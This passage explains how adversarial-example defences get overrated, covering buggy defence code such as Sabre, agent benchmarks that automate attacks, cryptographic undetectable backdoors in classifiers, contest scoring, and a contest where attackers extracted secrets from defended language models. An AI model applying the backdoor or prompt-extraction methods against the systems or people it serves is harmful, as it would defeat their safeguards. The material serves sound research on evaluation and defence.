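The last column comes from attacks built on networks that were not used in the training. As robustness to these attacks rose, the score against the network's own one-step attack fell. Part of the fall came from less training on such images, but the attack had also become more effective, reaching 13% to 18% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 7%.

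However, an attacker with full access who made a random move or took several gradient steps did about as well against ensemble training as against one-step training. Ensemble training reduced the masking without making the network robust to white-box attacks. It was more useful against attackers who could not see the weights, and a network of this kind won the first round of the NIPS 2017 contest. Ensemble training lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points, required suitable fixed networks, and took 280 passes through the training images, compared with 187 for one-step training. The gradients of the fixed networks never change, so a designer can compute them once in advance.

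Multi-step training uses a stronger attack. Where one long step fails to find an adversarial example, seven short ones will often succeed, and Uesato and colleagues found hardly any obscurity in a network trained with PGD. In tests by Wong and colleagues, seven-step training took more than five times as long as one-step training and raised robust accuracy by about five percentage points. Two steps are not always enough, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw two-step training collapse at larger perturbation budgets. Gradient-free attacks would avoid misleading gradients, but Uesato and colleagues consider them far too slow to run at every training step.

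A third approach penalises bends in the loss directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's version, GradAlign, adds the following term to the training loss, where $\eta$ is a random change within the budget:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big].$$

The term is zero when the gradient has the same direction at both points, and about 1 after a collapse. With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse in 200 passes at 8/255, or in shorter runs at budgets of up to 32/255. It was about three times slower than plain FGSM training because it requires differentiating the gradient. GradAlign narrowed but did not close the gap to ten-step PGD training.

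Such a penalty could make a network look smooth without making it robust. Gomes's figures for two related methods show little sign of this. CURE, which penalises curvature, kept 35.5% accuracy under PGD and 33.5% under AutoAttack. A penalty on how strongly the outputs react to small input changes, at its strongest setting, kept 13.0% under PGD and 10.0% under AutoAttack.

The safeguard that takes the least computation is to check for the collapse during training. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images after each pass, and stopped training when accuracy on the attacked images suddenly fell. The check adds almost nothing to the training time, but in the first of their two runs that collapsed, stopping early left the network with 71.1% accuracy on unaltered images, about 11 points less than seven-step training.

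## Defence code that is hard to read or contains errors

An attacker who can't run or understand a defence's code has to use standard attacks, which masked gradients stop. The defence then keeps its high score because nobody has tested it properly.

A defence's code can make it hard to test for several reasons. The designer may obfuscate the code, for instance by giving variables meaningless names or adding operations that cancel out. More often the defence has more parts than it needs, and a reader can't tell which ones matter. The designer may also publish the code without the trained weights. Anyone who wants to test the model then has to train their own copy, and the designer can object that the copy was trained wrongly. The code may also contain a bug that corrupts the gradient, which usually misleads the designer as well as the tester.

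Most of these obstacles are probably accidental. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers for defences with public code and picked out 211 that differed enough to be worth attacking separately. They could get only 46 to run. Most of the others still failed after a few hours' work, usually because they relied on outdated software libraries or came without instructions for installation or training.

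Accidental bugs still tend to favour the defence. A designer looks for the cause when a bug makes her model seem less robust than it is, but if the bug makes it seem more robust, she has the result she hoped for and may publish it. Attackers have the opposite bias, as the mistake in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere suggests.

The score is equally uninformative whether the designer hid a fault in the code or overlooked it. But a deliberate fault can be harder to find by inspection, because the designer can choose one that inspectors are likely to miss.

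### Sabre

Alec Diallo and Paul Patras presented Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. Sabre filters an image to remove the attacker's noise, then reconstructs it before classification. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) pointed out that two of Sabre's published results could not be right.

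One result was an accuracy of over 60% on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. No pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, so at this budget the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square. The model then receives the same input each time, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of images showing the most common digit, about one in ten.

The other was an accuracy of 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. According to Carlini, Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre removes noise from its inputs and so makes them easier to classify. Carlini answered that an "attack" that returned every image unchanged would then be stronger than the ones in the paper. An attacker can leave an image unchanged under any perturbation budget, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

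The cause was one line in the evaluation code, which applied BPDA to Sabre's whole transformation of the image. This replaced the transformation's own derivative, which was evidently useful, with a worse substitute. When Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper and changed nothing else, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%, as he reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024).

Diallo and Patras told him that the code they had released was incomplete, and published a new version. It contained a component, not described in the paper, that rounds values to a precision that depends on the perturbation budget. The formula in the code rounds to whole numbers for a budget of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST, and to one decimal place for 8/255. If the component acts on pixel values between 0 and 1, rounding to whole numbers suits handwritten digits, because nearly all their pixels are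 close to black or white and rounding undoes most changes of 0.3. Rounding is less suitable for photographs, where many pixels lie close to a rounding threshold and a small change can push them across it.

This time the evaluation needed BPDA on the rounding step, but the new code did not use it there. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the revised defence.

The designers then said the defence needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini writes that he emailed them six times in six weeks to ask for the details, appealed to the conference's programme chairs without success, and published his findings on 6 May 2024. Later that month the designers sent him new code with major changes that were also missing from the paper. He disabled one line and broke the defence a third time.

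Diallo and Patras defended omitting the new component by saying that it was not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini accepts that researchers may release code with bugs, especially after tidying it for publication. But he argues that if the component was unnecessary, the defence was insecure without it, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it. His argument is sound, since accuracy without the component was 0%, and anyone who had built Sabre from the published description would have had a defence that failed completely.

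Nothing in this account suggests that the designers meant to deceive anyone. The reviewers missed the impossible figures too. The year before, the same conference had accepted a similar paper, which reported that attacks with a budget of 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time, although a budget of 1 is enough to replace any image with any other.

### Defences with many components

A defence can be hard to evaluate even if its code has no bugs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. By then, designers tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. The designers of all thirteen claimed white-box robustness, and the source code was public or available on request. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially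 reduced the accuracy of every defence, in most cases to that of an undefended model. Twelve of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

The designers' own attacks had often been too complicated. Someone who attacks a defence with several components will usually write a loss with one term for each and maximise the sum. Take a classifier combined with a detector that rejects suspicious images. Let $a$ be the margin by which an altered image fools the classifier, and $b$ the margin by which it gets past the detector. The attack succeeds only if both are positive. With invented numbers, two candidate images might compare as follows:

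| Altered image | $a$ | $b$ | $a+b$ | $\min(a,b)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | 8 | −2 | Rejected by the detector |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Successful attack |

An attack that maximises $a+b$ selects image A and fails, even with perfect gradients. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because a higher value does not mean a better attack. The smaller of the two margins would be a consistent loss here. Each further component adds a term and a weight to tune, so there are more ways to get the loss wrong.

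Their attacks were simpler in every case than those the defences' designers had used. They started with plain gradient descent and a suitable loss, and added complications only when that failed. For six of the thirteen defences, they identified one or two components that the protection depended on and concentrated on those.

Against defences that detect adversarial examples, they often used a single loss in place of several. The attacker picks an ordinary image $x^*$ from another class and looks for an altered image $x'$ within the budget that minimises

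$$\|h(x') - h(x^*)\|^2,$$

where $h$ stands for the values at some inner layer of the network. If the two images match closely there, all the later layers, and any detector that reads them, receive almost the same values as they would for a genuine image. The attacker doesn't need a separate term for each.

An earlier study, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), tested whether several weak defences combine to make a strong one. It attacked feature squeezing, which combines several ways of simplifying an image, and a combination of detectors. Small alterations to images defeated both, and neither combination was significantly more robust than its individual parts. The extra components therefore gave the attacker more to read without making the model much harder to fool.

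k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences, masked gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values it keeps, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is of little use. Because the paper disclosed the masking and explained how it worked, an attacker could tell at once that she needed a method less dependent on the exact gradient.

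Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general. They also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked against all the defences and each attack needed tuning by hand.

### Machines as readers

*AutoAdvExBench* tests how far language models can automate this work. An AI agent, a language model that can read files and run programs, receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must produce altered images within a fixed budget. The agent breaks a defence if it reduces the defended model's accuracy to less than half of what it was without an attack.

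The benchmark has two sets of defences. The first contains 51 implementations in research code, from the 46 papers whose code Carlini and colleagues could get to run. The second contains 24 exercises from a self-study course, whose authors had rewritten published defences to be as easy to analyse as possible. The last two rows of the table come from the final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

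| Attacker | Exercises broken | Defences in research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

(The figure of 13% is approximate. The first version of the paper also gives counts of 6 and 9 out of 51 for the same model.)

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The agents in the table instead worked through four steps: run the defence as a single function from image to probabilities, make that function differentiable, try FGSM, and extend it to a multi-step attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, before it tried to compute a gradient. Many defences altered the image with complicated code that the agent could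 not convert. It also sometimes rejected its own correct version of a randomised defence because the outputs did not match exactly.

The other 20 failures involved gradients. Some defences had a component without an obvious smooth substitute. In one case the agent replaced such a component's derivative with the sum of the input pixels, which ran without errors but was useless for an attack. When a defence still had obfuscated gradients at the final step, the agent never found the right remedy. So at that time, the claim that adaptive attacks need human judgement still held for the harder defences.

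The gap between the columns overstates the effect of messy code alone, because the two sets contain different defences. Sixteen of the 51 also used an early version of the TensorFlow library, and no model broke any of those, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that do not exist in that version. Without those sixteen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of 35, or 31%, compared with 54% of the exercises. A fairer test would give the same agent the same defence in tidy and untidy code.

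The models' training data may also have included published attacks on some of the defences. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, since giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

An agent's attempt to break a defence cost about $0.50 to $4, depending on the model, so anyone can try an agent on every new defence, even if it fails most of the time. Hard-to-read code used to protect a robustness claim partly because few experts had the time to work through it.

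The strongest single model in the table dates from 2025, and the evidence on newer ones is indirect. In *ExploitGym*, a benchmark built on real software such as the Linux kernel, an agent receives an input that triggers a known flaw and must turn it into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120, which suggests that agents can now work with large, untidy programs. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, which suggests that they can automate some of attack design. The rates in the table are therefore probably out of date, but neither result involved the code of an image defence, so it is uncertain by how much.

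Designers could respond by making their code harder for machines to read. *Acoda* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find combinations of code obfuscations that mislead language models. The technique is meant to protect software from analysis, but a designer could also apply it to a defence.

### What perfect obfuscation could hide

There is a limit to how much any obfuscation can protect. Cryptographers have defined an ideal obfuscator $O$, which turns a program $P$ into a program $O(P)$ with the same outputs. Whatever an attacker can efficiently learn from the code of $O(P)$, she could also have learned by sending inputs to $P$ and looking at the outputs. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their proof uses two programs that share a pair of random secret strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

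$$C(x) = \begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x = \alpha,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad D(P) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(\alpha) = \beta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$D$ takes another program's code as input and runs it on $\alpha$, with a time limit. Obfuscation does not change what $C$ computes, so someone who has the obfuscated code of both programs can give $O(C)$ to $O(D)$ and get the answer 1. This one step distinguishes $C$ from a program that always returns 0. Someone who can only send inputs has no code for $C$ to give to $D$. She sees only zeros from $C$ unless she guesses $\alpha$, and with 128-bit strings each guess has a chance of about 1 in $3\times10^{38}$, so in practice she cannot tell the two programs apart.

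These programs are contrived, and the theorem does not rule out an ideal obfuscation of a particular image classifier. But even ideal obfuscation would only limit the attacker to black-box access, where query-based and transfer attacks can still succeed. If she can run the obfuscated model on her own computer, she has an advantage over someone attacking a withheld model through its owner's website, because nobody can count or limit her queries.

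### Weaknesses that inspection cannot find

Instead of making the whole model unreadable, a dishonest designer can do better by hiding adversarial examples in a model that looks normal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how, using the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers a classifier $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly change any application $x$, perhaps by altering a few digits of the requested amount, to get an $x'$ for which $\tilde h$ gives the opposite answer. Every application has such an $x'$, so the classifier's robust accuracy is zero for any perturbation budget that allows the change.

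They give three constructions, which rest on different assumptions:

| Models | Assumption | Who cannot detect the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Nobody can forge a digital signature | Someone who can only send inputs |
| Random Fourier features | The Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard | Someone with the code, weights and training data |
| Random networks with one hidden layer | The sparse PCA problem is hard | Someone with the code, weights and training data |

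A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check with a public key. In outline, the altered classifier checks whether some insignificant digits of the input form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the key-holder wants, and otherwise it answers as before. Nobody without the private key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone who reads the code may notice the check, but still can't produce a signature. This is a provable form of gradient masking, because any smooth substitute that led an attacker to one of these adversarial examples could be used to forge signatures.

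The second construction withstands a full reading of the model. Random Fourier features are a method in which the first layer consists of random waves and training sets only their weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution. A dishonest trainer chooses a small secret change $s$ and draws the vectors so that the product $g_i^\top s$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to any input then shifts each wave by about half a period. This reverses the sign of nearly every term, and therefore the final answer, whatever weights the training produced. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm, and rigs only the random draws. Under the assumption in the table, no efficient method can distinguish these draws from honest ones. Such a method would also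 solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard.

The sparse PCA problem is to detect a hidden direction that involves only a few variables and along which random data vary more than expected. It is assumed to be hard because finding a group of fully connected points planted in a random network is assumed to be hard.

Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and someone has an undetectable backdoor for it. Any efficient test must then pass almost the same share of robust classifiers as of backdoored ones, since otherwise the test could be used to detect the backdoor. Because the backdoored classifiers have adversarial examples, an efficient test that never passes a model with adversarial examples must also reject nearly all the robust ones.

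Goldwasser and colleagues write that this applies to any robust training method anyone may develop. Their signature construction supports the claim for tests that only send inputs. To show the same for tests with full access, someone would first have to build an undetectable backdoor for that training method. Goldwasser and colleagues did so only for two kinds of model, both much simpler than a modern image classifier. Their proofs also rely on unproven assumptions, though cryptographers widely believe most of them.

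The result hardly applies to defences that fail by accident. Carlini found Sabre's bugs by reading the code, and inspection remains a good way to find such errors. But if the company that trains a model may be dishonest, a buyer can't establish that the model is robust by reading its code and failing to break it. She needs some control over how the company trains or uses the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several ways a buyer could protect herself against a backdoor. She could supply the random numbers used in training and require the company training the model to prove that it ran the training correctly. Such proofs take much more computation than the training itself, and they don't solve the problem if she hired the company for its expertise rather than its computers. She could also train the finished model a little further in the hope of damaging the backdoor, but a signature-based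 backdoor can survive this.

The buyer's other option is to add random noise to every input, as in randomised smoothing. That method's guarantee holds for a backdoored classifier too, but a trainer who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change to the input than the guarantee covers.

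## How hidden models distort contest results

A defence can score well without masked gradients or unreadable code if the attackers never receive the model. Several contests between attackers and defenders have withheld it. The attackers in such a contest want the defence to fail, which is one clear advantage over a designer's own test. But they have to build their adversarial examples on other models, and a defence may do well just because it differs from those models in a way nobody guessed.

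### The NIPS 2017 contest

Google Brain organised a contest for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Kurakin and colleagues report that the final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks. Of the attacks, 91 were non-targeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. The other 65 were targeted and had to produce a particular wrong label.

Every team submitted a program, and the organisers ran them all:

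1. They divided 5,000 unpublished photographs into batches of 100 and gave each batch a perturbation budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255, chosen at random.
2. They ran every attack on every batch, with a limit of 500 seconds per batch, and cut back any alteration that exceeded the budget.
3. They gave the altered images to every defence and counted the correct labels.

Attackers could not send images to the defences and see the answers, so they had to build adversarial examples that would fool models in general. (The later *Adversarial Vision Challenge* let attackers query individual models.) Three practice rounds gave the teams some idea of how well they were doing. The time limit may also have held attackers back, since four of the five best non-targeted attacks used more than 420 of the 500 seconds allowed.

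A defence's score was its average accuracy over the attacks. If $R_{A_j}$ is its accuracy under attack $A_j$, and $m$ attacks count, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_{A_j}.$$

The published totals imply that $m$ was 145. The other 11 attacks presumably crashed or ran out of time, since the rules excluded any that did. The winning defence, from a Tsinghua University team that also won both attack tracks, scored 95.3%.

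### How the winning defence worked

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, describe the winning method. A denoiser is a network that takes an altered image $x'$, predicts the attacker's noise $D(x')$ and subtracts it. The classifier then receives

$$\hat{x} = x' - D(x').$$

Liao and colleagues first tried the obvious way to train a denoiser, which is to make the pixels of $\hat{x}$ match those of the original image $x$. At 16/255, this removed more than 60% of the pixel noise, but the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 14% against attacks built using the classifier itself. The small amount of remaining noise grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it changed the prediction.

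They therefore trained the denoiser to reduce the difference inside the classifier instead:

$$\|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1,$$

where $f_l$ stands for the values at a late layer, such as the logits, and the bars for the sum of the absolute differences. The classifier's own weights stay fixed. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 on ImageNet with each denoiser. The "bare classifier" is Inception v3 without a denoiser.

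| Defence | No attack | Built on the bare classifier, 4/255 | Built on the bare classifier, 16/255 | Built on Inception v4, 4/255 | Built on Inception v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Denoiser trained on logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The denoiser trained on logits produced images with more pixel noise than the attacked images. It removed some of the attacker's changes and added its own, which pushed the classifier back towards the right answer. It had learned to counteract the kinds of changes in its training data.

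For the contest, the team trained denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, most of them multi-step attacks on several networks at once, like the team's own winning non-targeted attack. These were roughly the attacks other teams were likely to submit, so training on them was a sensible way to raise the average score. The final entry combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, and averaged their logits.

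Liao and colleagues call the attacks built on the bare classifier "white-box", though they acknowledge in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner's term for such attacks is "oblivious". The attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know that a denoiser stood in front of it.

### The denoiser under white-box attack

Liao and colleagues presented the denoiser at CVPR 2018, a computer-vision conference, and released their code and trained weights. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. This reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 4/255. They could also make the model give any label they chose on every image they tried.

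They did not have to adapt PGD. The denoiser is a neural network without rounding or random choices, so the gradient passes through it like any other layer, and BPDA or averaging over random draws would have been pointless. The contest attackers had lacked only the denoiser itself. Secrecy had therefore made the defence look robust, as gradient masking does in other defences, and once the weights were public the defence gave no protection.

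The other defence Athalye and Carlini tested, Pixel Deflection, was not the contest winner and failed for a different reason. It replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. The replacement step has no useful derivative, so they needed BPDA to get a gradient through it. Accuracy then fell to 0%, as it had for the denoiser. An attacker with the weights of both defences could break the denoiser with a standard tool, but had to notice and work around the gradient masking to break Pixel Deflection.

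Athalye and Carlini attacked the released code, not the contest entry, which averaged four classifiers with denoisers. An average of differentiable networks is differentiable, so PGD should also work on the contest entry, but they do not report testing this.

They also argue that resisting oblivious attackers has no practical value. Carlini and Wagner had defined this attacker only to show that some defences failed even against an extremely weak opponent. A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present, and someone with black-box access may know the type of defence without having its weights. Liao and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are unlikely in practice, so protection against black-box attacks is more desirable. That may be true, but the contest attackers were at a greater disadvantage than most black-box attackers, because they did not know they faced a denoiser.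 An attacker who knew could have trained a similar one and attacked that, and the contest result is weak evidence of how well the defence would have held up.

The contest also included a network whose score fell after its weights were released. Tramèr and colleagues had made it by ensemble adversarial training. In the first practice round it came first of 70 entries with 95.3%, which was also the winning score in the final. They then released the weights. In the final round the same network served as a baseline, scored 77.3% and came 56th. The release does not explain the whole fall, since the attacks had improved in the meantime and the organisers used new images. But at least one submitted attack reduced the network's accuracy to 1.9%, which is hard to imagine without access to the weights.

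### What an average hides

After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most. Ranked by this measure, the leading entries come out in a very different order:

| Final rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denoisers with four classifiers | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding, with the released network | 92.4% | 25.2% |
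| 3 | Team Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | Team erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Team Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Random changes to the image, with the released network | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | The released network alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The second-placed team used a kind of random resizing defence whose accuracy Athalye and colleagues later reduced to zero by averaging over the random draws. Both of the contest's leading methods therefore failed completely against white-box attacks.

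Robust accuracy cannot exceed the figure in the last column. The winner's official score was 95.3%, but the contest's own data show that its robust accuracy was at most 11.8%. That bound comes from attacks by people who could neither see nor query the defence.

The true figure may be lower still, because different attacks can fool a model on different images. If one attack fools it on half the images and a second attack on the other half, its accuracy under each is 50%, but its robust accuracy is zero. In symbols,

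$$R \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \mathbf{1}\big[f(A_j(x_i))=y_i\big] \;\le\; \min_j R_{A_j} \;\le\; \text{score}.$$

The last column of the table gives the third of these quantities. The second, which takes the worst attack for each image separately, would be a tighter bound.

With 145 attacks, a single one can change a defence's score by at most 0.7 points, and the winning denoiser led by 3.0 points. If someone had entered a white-box attack that reduced the denoiser's accuracy to 0% and did not affect its rivals, the denoiser's score would have fallen from 95.3% to 94.7%, and it would still have won.

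Weak attacks count as much as strong ones in the average. More than two-fifths of the submitted attacks were targeted, and Kurakin and colleagues describe these as much weaker than the non-targeted ones. Each additional attack that fools almost no defences raises all the scores and narrows the gaps between the leading defences. A defence's score therefore depends partly on who enters the contest, whereas a real attacker would use the strongest method available.

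Averaging also gave attackers little reason to study any particular defence. An attack's score was its average success rate against the 105 defences that counted. An attack that always fooled the winning defence but never fooled any other would have scored less than 1%, while the organisers' plain FGSM baseline scored 34.6%. A team that wanted to win was better off looking for alterations that fooled many ordinary networks than for the weakness of the best defence.

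Tramèr and colleagues note that defences based on ensemble adversarial training did better under the worst attack. The entry in 24th place supports this, especially since some attackers had directly targeted the released network inside it. But its score of 53.6% is also only an upper bound, because the attackers did not have the complete defence. The released network scored just 1.9% without the defence's random changes, so much of the difference may come from those changes disrupting attacks prepared for the network alone.

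### Why the winner tends to be the luckiest entry

A contest picks the highest score out of many, and this favours entries whose scores are too high. Write the score as

$$S = R + O,$$

where $R$ is true robust accuracy and $O$ is the obscurity to the permitted attacks. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that $R$ and $O$ are independent and normally distributed across the entries, with standard deviations of 5 and 15 points. Defences would then differ more in how badly they frustrate the attackers than in how robust they are. If an entry scores $s$ points above the average, its expected advantage in true robustness is

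$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_O^2}\,s = \frac{25}{25+225}\,s = 0.1\,s.$$

On average, then, only a tenth of the winner's lead over the mean score comes from true robustness. With 107 entries, the best score would typically be about 40 points above the mean. About 4 of those points would come from robustness and the other 36 from obscurity. The most robust entry would be nearly 13 points more robust than average, but it would probably not win. A randomly chosen rival would be more robust than the winner more than a quarter of the time.

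More entries would increase the winner's lead, but robustness would still account for a tenth of it. More attacks of the same kind would do little to raise that share, because they would all lack the same access. The share rises only if the obscurity varies less between entries. Attacks strong enough to reduce the standard deviation of the obscurity from 15 points to 5 would raise the share to a half, and reducing it to 2 points would raise the share to 86%.

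The result also depends on the assumption of independence. If $\rho$ is the correlation between robustness and obscurity, the share becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2+\rho\,\sigma_R\sigma_O}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_O^2+2\rho\,\sigma_R\sigma_O}.$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Share of the lead that is true robustness |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0 | 10% |
| −0.33 | 0% |
| −0.5 | −7% |

Robustness and the benefit from obscurity could be positively correlated if skilled teams produce models that are both more robust and harder to attack blindly. But there is also reason to expect a negative correlation, because a score can rarely exceed the model's accuracy on unaltered images, which leaves obscurity less room to raise a robust model's score. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images, could not have scored much above that in such a contest, while a model with 98% accuracy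 and no robustness could score up to 98%. If the correlation were below about −0.33, the winner would tend to be less robust than the average entry.

Real scores do not follow a normal distribution near the top of the scale, and the five best entries of 2017 all scored between 91% and 95%. The calculation therefore shows how selection can mislead, but the size of the effect in that contest is unknown. To measure it, someone would have to attack every entry with full access.

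### Two challenges that later released their weights

In *MNIST challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited anyone to attack an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. They published the architecture and training code but kept the weights and random seed secret. Their *CIFAR10 challenge* of the same year used the same rules. Participants submitted an altered copy of the whole test set, and the organisers replied with the network's answer for each image. Participants therefore learned more than the NIPS attackers did.

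The organisers also published a hash of each weights file at the start. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice nobody can find a different file with the same hash. When the organisers released the weights in October and December 2017, anyone could check that participants had been attacking those same weights. The organisers then opened a second ranking for white-box attacks.

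The table shows the accuracy remaining under the best attack at each stage. The white-box record for CIFAR-10 comes from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019).

| Stage | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights secret | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| Organisers' own PGD after the release | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| Best later white-box attack | 88.00% (2021) | 44.03% (2019) |

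Access to the weights and more time to improve the attacks reduced accuracy by 4.8 points on MNIST and 19.4 points on CIFAR-10. Most of the fall on CIFAR-10 came when the organisers ran 20 steps of PGD on the released network. Nearly two more years of work by attackers lowered accuracy by only another 3 points. Gowal and colleagues got their result by running PGD towards each wrong class separately instead of towards whichever was closest. They found that even ordinary PGD, with carefully chosen settings, reduced accuracy on MNIST to 88.21%, almost as low as the best attack ever submitted did.

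These falls are much smaller than the denoiser's drop from 95.3% to 0%, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the challenges ranked attacks by their individual results and the contest averaged them. The average over the listed black-box attacks is 95.8% on MNIST and 70.1% on CIFAR-10, so the falls measured from these averages would be 7.8 and 26 points. The denoiser's fall would be only 11.8 points if measured from its worst contest result, because the contest attackers had already found most of its weakness.

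The final accuracies are easier to interpret. The two adversarially trained networks still classified 88% and 44% of images correctly after years of attacks by people who had the weights. The denoiser classified none correctly, at half the perturbation budget used for CIFAR-10. Photographs in 1,000 classes are harder to defend than digits, but a defence with 0% robust accuracy isn't useful on any task. Secrecy had also inflated the CIFAR-10 network's score, by up to 19 points, but it wasn't that network's only protection.

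The CIFAR-10 network is no longer impressive in itself. On RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, a 2020 model that keeps 60.04% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 ranks only 33rd.

### Decoys in a language-model contest

Secrecy played a similar part in a contest where defenders had to stop a language model from revealing a six-character string, as *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports. Defenders could write instructions for the model and add filters that changed its answers. A model that refuses every request would keep any secret, so the organisers first tested whether each defended model was still useful for ordinary questions. Of 72 submitted defences, 44 passed.

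The organisers did not show attackers the instructions or the filters, but these attackers, unlike those at NIPS, could talk to each defended model before the scored phase began. In total, the teams held 137,063 conversations with the models, and attackers bypassed all 44 defences at least once.

How successes are counted matters as much here as it did in the image contest. Only 4% of the conversations ended with a correct guess of the secret, so an average over conversations would give the defences a success rate of 96%, close to the denoiser's score. But attackers succeeded in 610 of the 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence, or 51%, and they guessed every defence's secret at least once. The 96% figure overstates the defences' success partly because many of the conversations were only trials.

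The organisers scored each defence by how many teams broke it. To encourage attackers to concentrate on the hardest defences, they cut a defence's value to attackers by 15% each time a team broke it. A defence that only one team had broken was therefore worth more than four times as much as one that ten teams had broken. At NIPS, by contrast, an attacker who specialised in the strongest defence would have scored almost nothing.

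All three winning defences used decoys, which are false secrets placed next to the real one. Decoys make an attacker less sure whether she has found the real secret, but they don't make the model less likely to reveal it. This is security through obscurity, and it weakens as attackers learn which strings are false. One of the winning teams recognised this weakness in its own fixed decoys and added other measures. Debenedetti and colleagues still think decoys are worth developing if they can be designed to systematically increase the attacker's work.

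Attackers learned about the defences even though they were hidden. Many participants correctly assumed that other teams had the same ideas as they did. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the most successful attackers worked out exactly how the defences operated, partly because a filter's effect on the model's answers revealed information about the filter.

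## Contest rules that require openness

The denoiser won the 2017 contest because attackers never received it. A year later, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that would give attackers every model in full. Their two-line defence shows that a high score can mean little when the attacks are fixed in advance.

### How two lines defeat two attacks

The first line adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel value, and the second turns the classifier's outputs into ones and zeros.

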